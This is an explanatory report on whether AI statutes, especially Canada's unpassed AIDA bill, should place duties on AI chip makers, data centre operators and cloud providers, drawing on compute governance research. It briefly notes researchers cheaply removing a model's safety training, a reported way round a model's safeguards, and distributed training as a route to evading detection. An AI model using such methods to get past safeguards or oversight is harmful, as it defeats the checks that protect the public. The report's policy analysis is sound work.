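# Regulating AI hardware and infrastructure providers under AI law

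## The companies that supply AI's computing power

Building and running an AI system takes a great deal of equipment: specialised chips, servers to hold them, and data centres to power and cool the servers. Most AI statutes and bills place their duties on the companies that build or use AI systems. Several countries have yet to settle whether equipment suppliers should have duties too. The question came up in Canada when a non-profit proposed adding suppliers to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a 2022 bill that Parliament never passed.

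AI's computing power is usually called *compute*. An *AI chip* is a processor built for AI calculations, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). A *hardware supplier* designs, makes or sells AI chips or the servers that hold them. An *infrastructure provider* runs data centres or rents out compute.

### Training and running a model

The model behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. For each batch of text, the developer's software compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. During inference, the engineers' term for running the model, the parameters stay fixed while the model computes an answer to a user's question one word fragment at a time.

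Both jobs consist of huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions. A GPU does thousands of these at once, whereas an ordinary server's central processing unit suits tasks done in sequence. A data centre devoted to AI may need tens of thousands of GPUs or similar chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

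The first constraint on running a model is memory. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU that analysts still use as a unit of measurement, has 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it requires thirteen H100s, and serving many users requires many more copies of the model. For training, the constraint is time.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers measure a training job in total FLOP and hardware in FLOP per second, much as one measures a journey in kilometres and a car in kilometres per hour. The abbreviations look almost alike, which is a trap for anyone drafting a legal threshold. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. Then 10,000 of them working for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds,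 perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A single H100 would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to do the same job. Developers therefore link chips into a *computing cluster*, a set of chips connected closely enough to work on one training job. The connections matter as much as the chips because the chips have to combine their corrections repeatedly during training, and one slow link delays the whole cluster.

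FLOP per second is an imperfect measure of computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak speeds, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. But peak speed is a better guide to how well a chip trains models than to how well it runs them for users. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

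In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's AI compute at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute in the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. This growth reflects what researchers call scaling laws, the pattern that models tend to improve as developers add parameters, training data and compute together.

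### From chip design to user

Lawyers and economists use the term *value chain* for the sequence of companies whose work leads to an AI system in use. The chain can be long: Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, has rented Nvidia chips from the American company CoreWeave.

Nvidia designs the chips and leaves the manufacturing to contractors, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centre products. TSMC had 72.5% of all contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue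 hits record* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those for phones, but no other stage of the supply chain depends so heavily on one company's factories.

Server makers such as Dell and Foxconn make AI chips usable by combining them with memory, ordinary processors, network equipment and power supplies. The chips are now often sold as part of a whole cabinet, such as Nvidia's newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs so that they work as one machine. The chips alone cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes.

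The servers then go into a data centre. CoreWeave has leased much of its space from other companies, including Core Scientific. As a *data centre operator*, Core Scientific provides the building, power and cooling, while CoreWeave owns the machines inside. People in the industry describe a site by its electricity supply because that limits how much computing it can do. An advanced GPU draws up to 1,000 watts, according to the Congressional Research Service, so 10,000 of them need up to 10 megawatts, excluding cooling. Some analysts reserve the word "hyperscale" for sites that can draw more than 100 megawatts. A site drawing 100 megawatts uses as much electricity as 80,000 average American households.

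CoreWeave is a *cloud provider*, which rents compute to customers over a network. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of that, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and CoreWeave 2%. This market, too, is wider than AI, since it includes hosting for ordinary websites and databases.

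Cohere, the *developer*, uses the rented chips to train its models. Compute is among a developer's largest costs. Anthropic, a much bigger developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The *deployer* uses the model in practice. Royal Bank of Canada, for example, has worked with Cohere on an AI assistant for banking. The user comes last, and might be a bank employee who types in a question. Cohere and the bank are the only Canadian companies in this example, which will matter to anyone writing a Canadian statute.

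Few real supply chains divide so neatly. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, installs them in its own data centres and rents them to others. It also trains its Gemini models on them and uses those models in its search engine. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs. Google still has upstream partners, including Broadcom, which shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

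Amazon is similar. Nicole Foster of AWS told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in February 2024 that the company sells at three layers, with its own chips at the bottom, models in the middle and finished applications on top (*Evidence*, 2024). The middle layer included Amazon's own models alongside those of Cohere and Anthropic, so Amazon was competing with companies it supplied.

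Some AI developers also sell cloud services. Haranas reported that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, first entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic probably made the list more by selling access to its models than by renting out chips. A drafter who borrowed the industry's category of "cloud infrastructure services" might therefore include developers unintentionally.

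Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chen (2026) estimates in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, and that 26.8% of that went to Nvidia. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

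This concentration is attractive to a legislature because a rule for a handful of companies would reach most of the hardware. The rule would also affect a lot of computing besides the most advanced AI. Epoch AI tentatively estimated in May 2026 that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, did not use most of the world's AI compute.

### What each supplier controls and can know

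A company can fulfill a legal duty only as far as its information and power allow, and companies along the supply chain differ considerably in both.

A chip designer controls which features its chips have and who it first sells them to. It knows its direct buyers well. Nvidia, for example, often tells investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from the large cloud companies, and Epoch AI bases its estimates of chip ownership partly on those disclosures. The designer knows less after each resale. A server maker knows the delivery address, and a distributor may know the next customer, but neither necessarily learns who ends up using the machine. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2026 case in which data centres in third countries bought large numbers of advanced GPUs, and developers in countries under US export controls then reportedly used them remotely through local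 cloud companies. Even complete records of the chips' buyers and locations would not have identified those developers.

A data centre operator controls physical access, electricity and cooling. It knows who its tenants are, how much capacity each has contracted for, and how much electricity is used. An engineer can estimate the maximum number of chips from the electricity use, since 10 megawatts cannot power many more than 10,000 of the most power-hungry GPUs. It is harder for the operator to tell what the chips are computing, especially where the tenant owns the servers and keeps them in a locked area. Electricity use also does not clearly distinguish AI from other computing. Bills before the US Congress have used quite different power thresholds to define an AI data centre, and the Congressional Research Service sees this variation as a hint that AI data centres are hard to distinguish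 from others.

Of the three, the cloud provider is the most directly involved in the customer's computing. It can open, limit or close a customer's account. It knows the name on the account, the means of payment, which chips the customer rented and for how long, and whether the chips were linked. It bills in chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour), so the training job in the calculation above would appear as 10,000 × 24 × 100, or 24 million chip-hours. From that figure, the provider can calculate that the customer performed at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total if every chip had run at full speed throughout.

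That is only an upper limit. The same 24 million chip-hours could have gone into a thousand small projects, or into answering users' questions with a finished model. A customer might also divide one large project among several providers, each of which would see only its own part, and the name on the account may belong to a reseller. Billing records give a provider grounds to ask questions, but the provider cannot tell from them what the customer built.

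The developer of an AI system knows what data went into it and the results of any tests, and the deployer knows what the system is for and whom it affects. A lawmaker worried about a biased hiring tool therefore has little reason to turn to the companies that supply the computing power. The case for involving those suppliers is stronger when the worry is about developers who hide or are based in another country.

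### The legal vocabulary

A *bill* is a proposed law before a legislature. It becomes a *statute*, or act, once the legislature passes it and it receives formal approval. Because statutes are slow to change, legislatures commonly leave detail to *regulations*, which are binding rules the government makes under a power granted by a statute. In Canada, the federal cabinet or a minister usually makes them. Regulations cannot go beyond the power granted, so if a statute allows rules only for developers, a regulation cannot add cloud providers.

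A *schedule* is a list at the end of a statute, and the statute can let the government change the list without returning to the legislature. Canada's Controlled Drugs and Substances Act, for example, lets cabinet add substances to its schedules by order. A similar mechanism appeals to people who write AI law, because a figure for computing power or a list of chips may be out of date within a year or two.

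The law can impose a *duty* on a company before any harm occurs, or hold it *liable* afterwards. A duty applies whether or not anything goes wrong. If a statute obliged cloud providers to check who their customers are, a provider that failed to check could face a penalty even if every customer was harmless. To establish liability, a person who has suffered a loss must show in court that the company is legally responsible for it. The difference is especially large for suppliers, because a cloud provider, a developer and a deployer all make their own decisions between the sale of a chip and an injury to a member of the public. A court may well find the connection too remote, so liability alone would probably put little pressure on a chip maker.

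AI statutes usually address developers and deployers. In her testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Foster welcomed the Canadian minister's plans to make that distinction in AIDA. She defined developers as those who make general-purpose systems available and deployers as those who implement them. Under those definitions, AWS would have duties for its models and applications but not for renting out chips. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, so supplying cloud services does not by itself make a company a provider under the Act.

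Other laws apply to suppliers in the meantime. Export controls restrict where the most advanced chips may go. The EU's cybersecurity rules cover cloud and data centre companies, and its energy rules require larger data centres to report their energy consumption. In the United States, state and local governments issue most land use and building permits for data centres.

Rules for AI developers also affect suppliers indirectly. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate's banking committee, Flynn (2026) gave the example of a regulation on AI models, which would change how cloud companies allocate computing resources and plan new data centres, and so affect the market for chips. Flynn was speaking for the Information Technology Industry Council, whose 80 member companies include chip designers and cloud providers, and used the example to warn Congress against overly broad measures. This indirect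 effect is real, but it places no legal duty on suppliers. Regulators gain no right to see a cloud provider's customer records, and the provider can still rent to customers it has never identified.

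## Deciding whether suppliers belong in an AI law

A legislature that already regulates developers needs a reason to regulate their suppliers too. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), the non-profit that proposed adding suppliers to AIDA, believed there was one. Much of the published case comes from researchers who study *compute governance*, the use of computing power as a lever for AI policy. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

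1. The AI systems that could do the gravest harm take a very large amount of compute to build.
2. Governments can watch and control compute more easily than the other things developers need.
3. Suppliers can do some of that watching and controlling.
4. Rules for developers and deployers alone would leave gaps.

Critics accept that compute is probably the easiest input to control, but they argue that the amount a dangerous system needs is falling and that a government can often regulate the developer directly.

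### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates compute, data, algorithms and skilled people on how easily an outsider can detect, withhold and measure each one, and on how few companies supply it. Compute rated "high" on every count, and nothing else rated above "medium" on any. The ratings are judgements, and five of the nineteen researchers worked at OpenAI, a very large buyer of compute, but the reasons behind the ratings are concrete.

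Large-scale computing is detectable because it takes up so much space and power. A large cluster needs permits, a grid connection and a building that is visible on satellite images, so a regulator can work out who is equipped to train the largest models without waiting for an announcement. But even when a site is confirmed to be used for AI, outside observers cannot tell which model is in it. Only the companies inside can narrow that down, which is an argument for requiring infrastructure providers to report.

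Compute is also *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and only one customer can use it at a time. A regulator can therefore punish a company that breaks the law by having suppliers withhold compute. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has read a published method can pass it on. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. But people who want chips badly enough smuggle them, buy chip models the controls don't cover, or rent chips in another country. Denying a country chips for a long time also gives it a reason to build its own supply chain, and the government that imposed the controls then loses its leverage.

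The third property is that compute is *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips, look up their speed and multiply. The training job worked out earlier took 10,000 H100s a hundred days, so a regulator could reject a claim that a company with only 1,000 of them did it in under a thousand days. But the amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. A model no bigger than that, trained on other biological data, might help someone design a pathogen. Any duty that starts at a certain quantity of compute will miss such a model, and the right quantity is also hard to choose.

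Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*, and not only at TSMC and Nvidia. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a newcomer would need years to develop an alternative. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data centre GPU design at more than 90%. That figure now slightly overstates Nvidia's dominance, because Google's own TPUs account for nearly a fifth of the compute sold since 2022, on Epoch AI's estimates. A bigger difficulty for most legislatures is that these companies are in other countries. Canada can set conditions on the chips that enter or operate in Canada, but it has no practical way to supervise a design office in California or a factory in Taiwan.

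Sastry and colleagues say that governments can use these properties for visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (steering compute towards some projects and away from others) and enforcement. Governments allocate compute mostly through subsidies and public supercomputers, while supplier duties serve visibility and enforcement. The researchers disagreed about which policies would be desirable, so their paper is better evidence that supplier duties are possible than that they are wise.

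### Four roles for providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) identifies four roles that the companies running the hardware could play.

As *securers*, providers protect what is on their machines, for instance by preventing theft of a model's weights, or parameters. As *record keepers*, they hold basic data on who used how much compute, which investigators can use after an incident to trace a harmful system to a person or company. As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and some of their claims. If a statute requires developers to report training runs above a certain size, for example, the provider can confirm whether a customer's run exceeded it. As *enforcers*, they restrict service, for example by refusing to run a model whose developer lacks a required licence.

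Governments already require private intermediaries to do some of the state's checking. Airlines check identities and deny boarding, banks keep records and report suspicious transfers, and some countries make telecommunications companies retain customer data. Cloud providers have legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material. Because the principle is old, an objection to supplier duties has to be about AI in particular.

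One such objection is that providers cannot tell what their customers are doing. Heim and colleagues partly agree. They think providers can probably distinguish training from inference, mostly from information they already collect. For instance, a cluster serving the public constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while a training job mostly reads data stored nearby. But a provider cannot currently establish what data a developer used, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A duty to verify such things would be either empty or very intrusive, so a legislature should leave it out until the technology improves.

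Two of the four roles, verifying and enforcing, depend on there being rules for developers. A provider can perform the other two, guarding its buildings and keeping records, in a country with no AI statute. If a bill dropped developer licences but still told cloud providers to check for them, the checks would have no effect. Heim and colleagues therefore present their scheme as a complement to developer regulation.

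### Whether regulating developers is enough

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act on a developer without going through a supplier. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The models became available again on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). By 26 June the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026).

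Few companies can train models of this kind, and the government knows who they are. So why should an AI law also cover the companies that sell them electricity and chips?

The legal basis for the withdrawal was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the export regulations a strained fit and noted that in May 2025 the government had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing and no agreed standard of danger. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the executive order on AI from the same month relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued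 that the framework that followed was "voluntary" in name only, and Conner reported in October that the government had still not published it.

Congress could meet most of these complaints with a statute that set out the powers, the tests and a right of appeal, and none of them is that the government targeted the wrong company. The episode still shows that a government can regulate a large developer directly, which removes the case for a whole class of possible supplier duties. There is no good reason to make a cloud provider assess the safety of Anthropic's models when Anthropic can do the work, has the information and answers to the same government.

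The episode also had features that a legislature cannot count on in other cases. Anthropic was a known company headquartered in the United States, and it could switch off the service through which customers used its models.

One reason to include suppliers in an AI law is that they could help a regulator when a developer is unknown or untruthful. A statute that tells developers to register when they train a large model depends on their coming forward. Most will, but those who don't may be the ones the regulator most needs to know about. Tax authorities deal with the same problem by getting information from a second party. In Canada, an employee declares her wages, and her employer separately reports them to the government. A cloud provider's usage records could provide a similar check on developers. Heim and colleagues make this point about frontier developers, whose reports on their own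 work may become less reliable as the incentives to distort them grow.

A second record is most needed before a model is on sale. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why rules on deployment come too late for the most severe risks. First, running one copy of a model takes little compute, so once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, nobody can reliably find all the copies. Second, some harm does not depend on wide deployment. A model that designs a pathogen for one user has already done the damage, and a model with access to its developer's own code could cause trouble before it has any customers. These are reasons to regulate training, which a legislature can do by regulating developers. But a model in training has no users to complain and no public product to examine, so the company supplying the compute may be the only outsider that knows the training is happening.

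If a developer is in a country that ignores a Canadian regulator's letters, the regulator can still turn to the data centre in Quebec where the developer rents its chips. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar case, in which developers reached controlled chips through third countries and the local cloud company was the one with the customer's name. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering going further, with an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

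This reasoning works only while the foreign developer needs something in the regulating country. A developer can move its training to a place with fewer rules, so Heim and colleagues treat adoption by several countries as essential to their scheme. A country with a small share of the world's data centres should expect its duties to reach only the foreign developers who come to it. Liability for hosting would keep a Chinese model off reputable American clouds but would do little to the developer in Beijing, who could keep training and publishing models.

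That leaves models that anyone can download. When a person uses Claude or ChatGPT through the developer's own service, the developer can watch for abuse and close the account. Khawam observes that the developer loses control once the weights are public. The safeguards are often lost too. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU, though Meta had tested the model at length before publishing it.

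Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It attributed the rise to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets one program use another, and these resellers pass on access to models that someone else hosts.

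The NCSC's findings only partly support making cloud providers responsible for monitoring. A company that hosts a model can, in principle, discover and stop resellers, so developers and other hosts could deal with the reseller half of the problem. An open model with a trillion parameters fits on thirteen H100s, and a smaller one fits on a good desktop computer. An attacker who rents thirteen chips looks like an ordinary customer, and one who buys a computer is not a cloud customer, so a duty to report very large uses would catch neither. A more modest duty to know who holds an account and to respond when someone reports an attack coming from it could help. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack was new, so organisations would probably gain more from fixing their own software than from any rule on suppliers.

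### When training takes less compute

The case for supplier duties rests on the assumption that dangerous systems need enough hardware to be noticed, but engineers spend much of their time reducing the amount of hardware that AI systems need.

*The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling, which range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the threefold rate, the 10,000-chip training job discussed earlier would need about 370 of the same chips three years later to produce an equally capable model in the same time. At the sixtyfold rate, it would need three chips after two years. A legislature would have time to pass a law, see how it works and amend it at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the law would be obsolete before the regulations were ready. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute governance would probably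 become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes several ways developers can get more ability without a new large training run. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model for a new purpose, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. They can also let a finished model work for longer on each question. This last method uses a lot of compute, but only after training, where a training threshold does not apply. A cloud provider's records would still include it. In that respect, the change in technology weakens developer rules that start at a training threshold more than it weakens a duty to record how much compute each customer uses.

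Government restrictions on chips would probably not slow the efficiency gains themselves by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. The usual example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), export controls do seem to have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, but DeepSeek worked around the shortage and still produced highly competitive models.

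In reply, supporters of compute governance such as Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that efficiency gains also help the companies with the most chips. Those companies use the savings to build more capable models, as long as larger training runs keep yielding improvements. The compute needed to match last year's models falls, while the compute needed to build the best current model rises. A regulator who watches the largest users of compute will therefore still find the developers with the newest abilities.

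Whether this is reassuring depends on the harm. If defenders have better models than attackers, they can find and fix software flaws first, and an old model becomes less dangerous as the world's software improves. Such a lead helps much less against a pathogen. A model that could guide someone through making one would still be dangerous in five years, even if far better models existed, unless vaccines and screening had improved. The reply therefore supports a law that gives early warning of new abilities, but not one meant to keep a particular ability out of reach for good. Sastry and colleagues more or less concede this, and recommend using the best-equipped projects to develop defences while the lead lasts.

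The objection is therefore stronger against some duties than others. It rules out permanent technical limits, such as a proposal discussed by Sastry and colleagues for chips that communicate at full speed only with a fixed number of others, so that nobody could assemble a huge cluster. As the necessary cluster shrinks, the limit has to shrink with it, and chips already sold may be impossible to change. A duty on cloud providers to identify and report their largest customers can still work if someone keeps lowering the threshold. However, each reduction brings in more customers who are doing nothing wrong, so the duty becomes more expensive and less informative over time. A duty to protect the most valuable models from theft is hardly affected, because thieves will still want the best model available.

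The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* is sceptical of chip restrictions. It argues that the debate overrates the long-term importance of hardware and underrates the places where people use AI, including cloud services and identity systems. This argument supports a different kind of supplier duty, since someone persuaded by it would put less effort into tracking chips and more into asking cloud companies who their customers are.

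### When training is spread over many sites

Developers put their chips in one place because training needs fast connections between them. If that need weakened, a company could divide a large project among many sites too small to attract attention. Sastry and colleagues (2024) wrote that this might one day make large projects harder to detect. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded from simulations that a well-funded developer could already evade rules that depend on finding large clusters.

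This weakens any duty that applies only to large sites. A data centre operator with one small site would fall below the threshold and would not know about the others. It weakens duties on chip sales less, because the developer still has to get its hardware from somewhere, and a purchase of thousands of chips is large even if they are delivered to a hundred addresses. Rahman's recommended countermeasures follow that logic: chip tracking, forensic accounting, protection for whistleblowers, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

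Tracking also has gaps, since it depends on honest records at each resale and doesn't cover chips already in circulation. But distributed training gives a legislature a reason to want records from more than one kind of supplier. A seller who knows the quantity of chips sold and a cloud provider who knows the customer's account may each hold partial evidence of a training run that neither would recognise alone. A government office would have to combine their records, and if the bill didn't fund that office, the records would mostly go unused.

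### How far suppliers are from the harm

It seems unfair to hold a chip designer responsible for what a criminal does with a model several transactions later, and in most industries the law does not hold suppliers responsible for such distant misuse. Steel mills, for example, do not have to investigate burglaries committed with steel tools.

This kind of fairness depends on what the supplier could have known and done. *From Compute to Coercion*, which is about hostile operations between states that fall short of war, suggests setting a provider's duties according to how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows of the risk, how much control it has over the infrastructure, what means it can reasonably use, and how much leverage it has over the customer. The proposal concerns regulation that states should adopt and does not claim that international law binds the companies directly.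 It also works well as a guide for drafting laws on other subjects.

A chip designer rarely knows who later owns its chips. Requiring it to record sales is proportionate, but requiring it to ensure that nobody ever misuses the chips would punish it for things it could not prevent. A data centre operator whose tenants own their machines should lock the doors, check who enters and report break-ins, but it should not examine what the tenants compute. The cloud provider has the most knowledge and leverage of the three, so it can fairly bear more responsibility.

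Whether a supplier belongs in an AI law depends as much on the severity of the possible harm as on the supplier's distance from it. Sastry and colleagues would limit compute-based controls to cases where penalties after the event are inadequate because the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. That excludes most of what AI statutes deal with. If a bank unfairly refuses a mortgage because of its model's output, it can pay damages. The harm from an attack that disables a power grid for weeks could be too large to compensate, so the argument for acting beforehand extends to suppliers who can help without much burden.

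Remoteness is a good objection to making suppliers liable for whatever their customers do, but a weak one to a duty with a defined task, such as keeping a record for a set number of years, because the supplier then answers only for its own conduct. The objection also no longer holds when a provider has had specific notice of an attack and keeps serving the attacker.

### Cost and conflicts of interest

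Compliance has fixed costs, because a provider has to write procedures, train staff and build software however few customers it has. Going by the market shares given earlier, AWS earns thirteen times as much from cloud infrastructure as CoreWeave, so an identical compliance bill would take up a share of CoreWeave's revenue thirteen times as large, and a far larger share of a small Canadian provider's. Supplier duties could therefore strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

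Heim and colleagues expect the effect to be limited, because their proposal would cover only providers capable of supporting large-scale AI, and customers whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Sastry and colleagues also point to the small scale involved, estimating that data centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. This is a fair answer while the threshold is high, but the threshold will need to fall as training becomes more efficient. A duty that begins with five giant companies and hundred-million-dollar projects could, after several reductions, apply to a regional cloud company with a few hundred GPUs. A legislature cannot have both a threshold that keeps up with the technology and a permanent exemption for small providers, so it should decide early which it would give up.

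Another difficulty is that the largest cloud providers build AI themselves. A provider that examined a rival's training would learn how much compute the rival used and roughly when its next model would be ready. A provider with discretion to refuse service could be lenient with a customer who spends a great deal, which also worries Sastry and colleagues, or could use that discretion against a competitor. Something close to the latter has apparently happened. According to Transformer, a report from Amazon of a way round the model's safeguards prompted the government's move against Fable. The report may have been entirely justified, but Amazon competes with Anthropic as well as supplying it. A statute that made cloud providers judge their customers' conduct would raise suspicion of a competitive motive whenever a provider acted against a rival.

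Sastry and colleagues propose that public authorities set the conditions for access and providers carry them out. This removes most of the problem, because the conflict of interest rules out a duty on providers to decide who deserves compute, but not a duty to obey an order from a regulator or a court. The conflict is also a reason to ask for very little information, as is privacy.

Such an arrangement doesn't help when the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google. Heim and colleagues say the rules must cover this internal use, since otherwise a developer could escape them by owning its hardware. But when Google reports on its own use, the regulator has only one company's account, as it would under a developer rule. Several of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute also train leading models, so at the companies with the most compute, the regulator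 will often lack the second record that makes supplier duties attractive. For those companies, a regulator would need its own inspectors, or figures from the firms that made and sold the chips.

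## Canada's AI bill and the proposal to add hardware suppliers

The Canadian government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which was otherwise a privacy bill. The minister responsible later proposed new wording on who would have duties, and AIGS Canada twice asked the committee studying the bill to include hardware suppliers. The bill died in January 2025 before a final vote.

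### Whom the 2022 text covered

In its first version, AIDA relied on a defined term, "regulated activity". Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, printed the original wording together with the later amendments. A company carried out a regulated activity if, in the course of international or interprovincial trade, it did either of these things:

- (a) processed data relating to human activities, or made such data available, for the purpose of designing, developing or using an AI system;
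- (b) designed, developed or made available an AI system, or managed its operations.

A company within (b) was also "responsible" for the system and had to assess whether it was "high-impact", a term to be defined in regulations. If it was, the company had to reduce and monitor the risks of harm and biased output, and tell the minister about any material harm. A company that broke these rules risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The law firm BLG (2022) read the text as covering those who design, develop, provide or manage AI systems. Because "provide" here refers to the system itself, this reading leaves open whether the bill covered someone who provides only the computing power.

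Paragraph (b) would probably not have covered a company that owned 10,000 GPUs in a Quebec data centre and only rented them out. Such a company would not have designed, developed or offered an AI system. It would have kept the machines running, but its customers would have decided what ran on them, so it would be odd to say it managed the operations of their systems. The bill didn't define that phrase, though, and a provider that also ran a customer's model from day to day would have been more likely to be covered.

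It is less clear whether paragraph (a) covers an infrastructure provider. When a customer trains a chatbot on text that people wrote, the provider's servers process data relating to human activities, and the purpose is to develop an AI system. A court could still decide that the customer does the processing and the provider only supplies the machine. The privacy part of the same bill addressed this problem by giving fewer duties to a "service provider" that handles data for someone else, but AIDA made no such distinction.

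Even if paragraph (a) did apply, it would have imposed few duties. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, notes that AIDA would have created obligations for the use of anonymised data. A cloud provider covered only by (a) would have had to meet those obligations if it handled any anonymised data, and keep general records of how it met them. It would not have had to find out who its customers were or how much compute they used.

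A company that only sells chips is easier to classify. It processes no customer data after the sale, and a chip alone does not meet the bill's definition of an AI system, which covered systems that generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. A server maker that sold a machine with a model already installed would have had duties under the bill because it was making an AI system available.

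The offence in section 38 might have applied to suppliers. It would have made it a crime to possess or use personal information for the purpose of building or using an AI system, knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. It used the Criminal Code's definition of possession, which includes knowingly keeping something for another person's benefit. A cloud provider that kept storing stolen medical records after learning that a customer was training a model on them could therefore have been committing this offence. But the offence gave providers no reason to check what their customers stored, because a provider that never checked would not have been liable.

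The 2022 definitions were also a poor fit for regulating suppliers. An AI system had to process "data related to human activities", which describes a hiring tool or a chatbot but probably not a model trained on protein structures. "Harm" meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of systems that injure people or treat them unfairly, and a chip seller can do very little about either.

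### The minister's amendments

François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, outlined amendments in October 2023 and sent the committee the full text on 28 November. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), said in an accompanying guide that developers were worried about being held responsible for what happened to their systems after deployment. The amendments would have dropped "regulated activity" and the "responsible" person, and divided the duties for high-impact systems among three roles.

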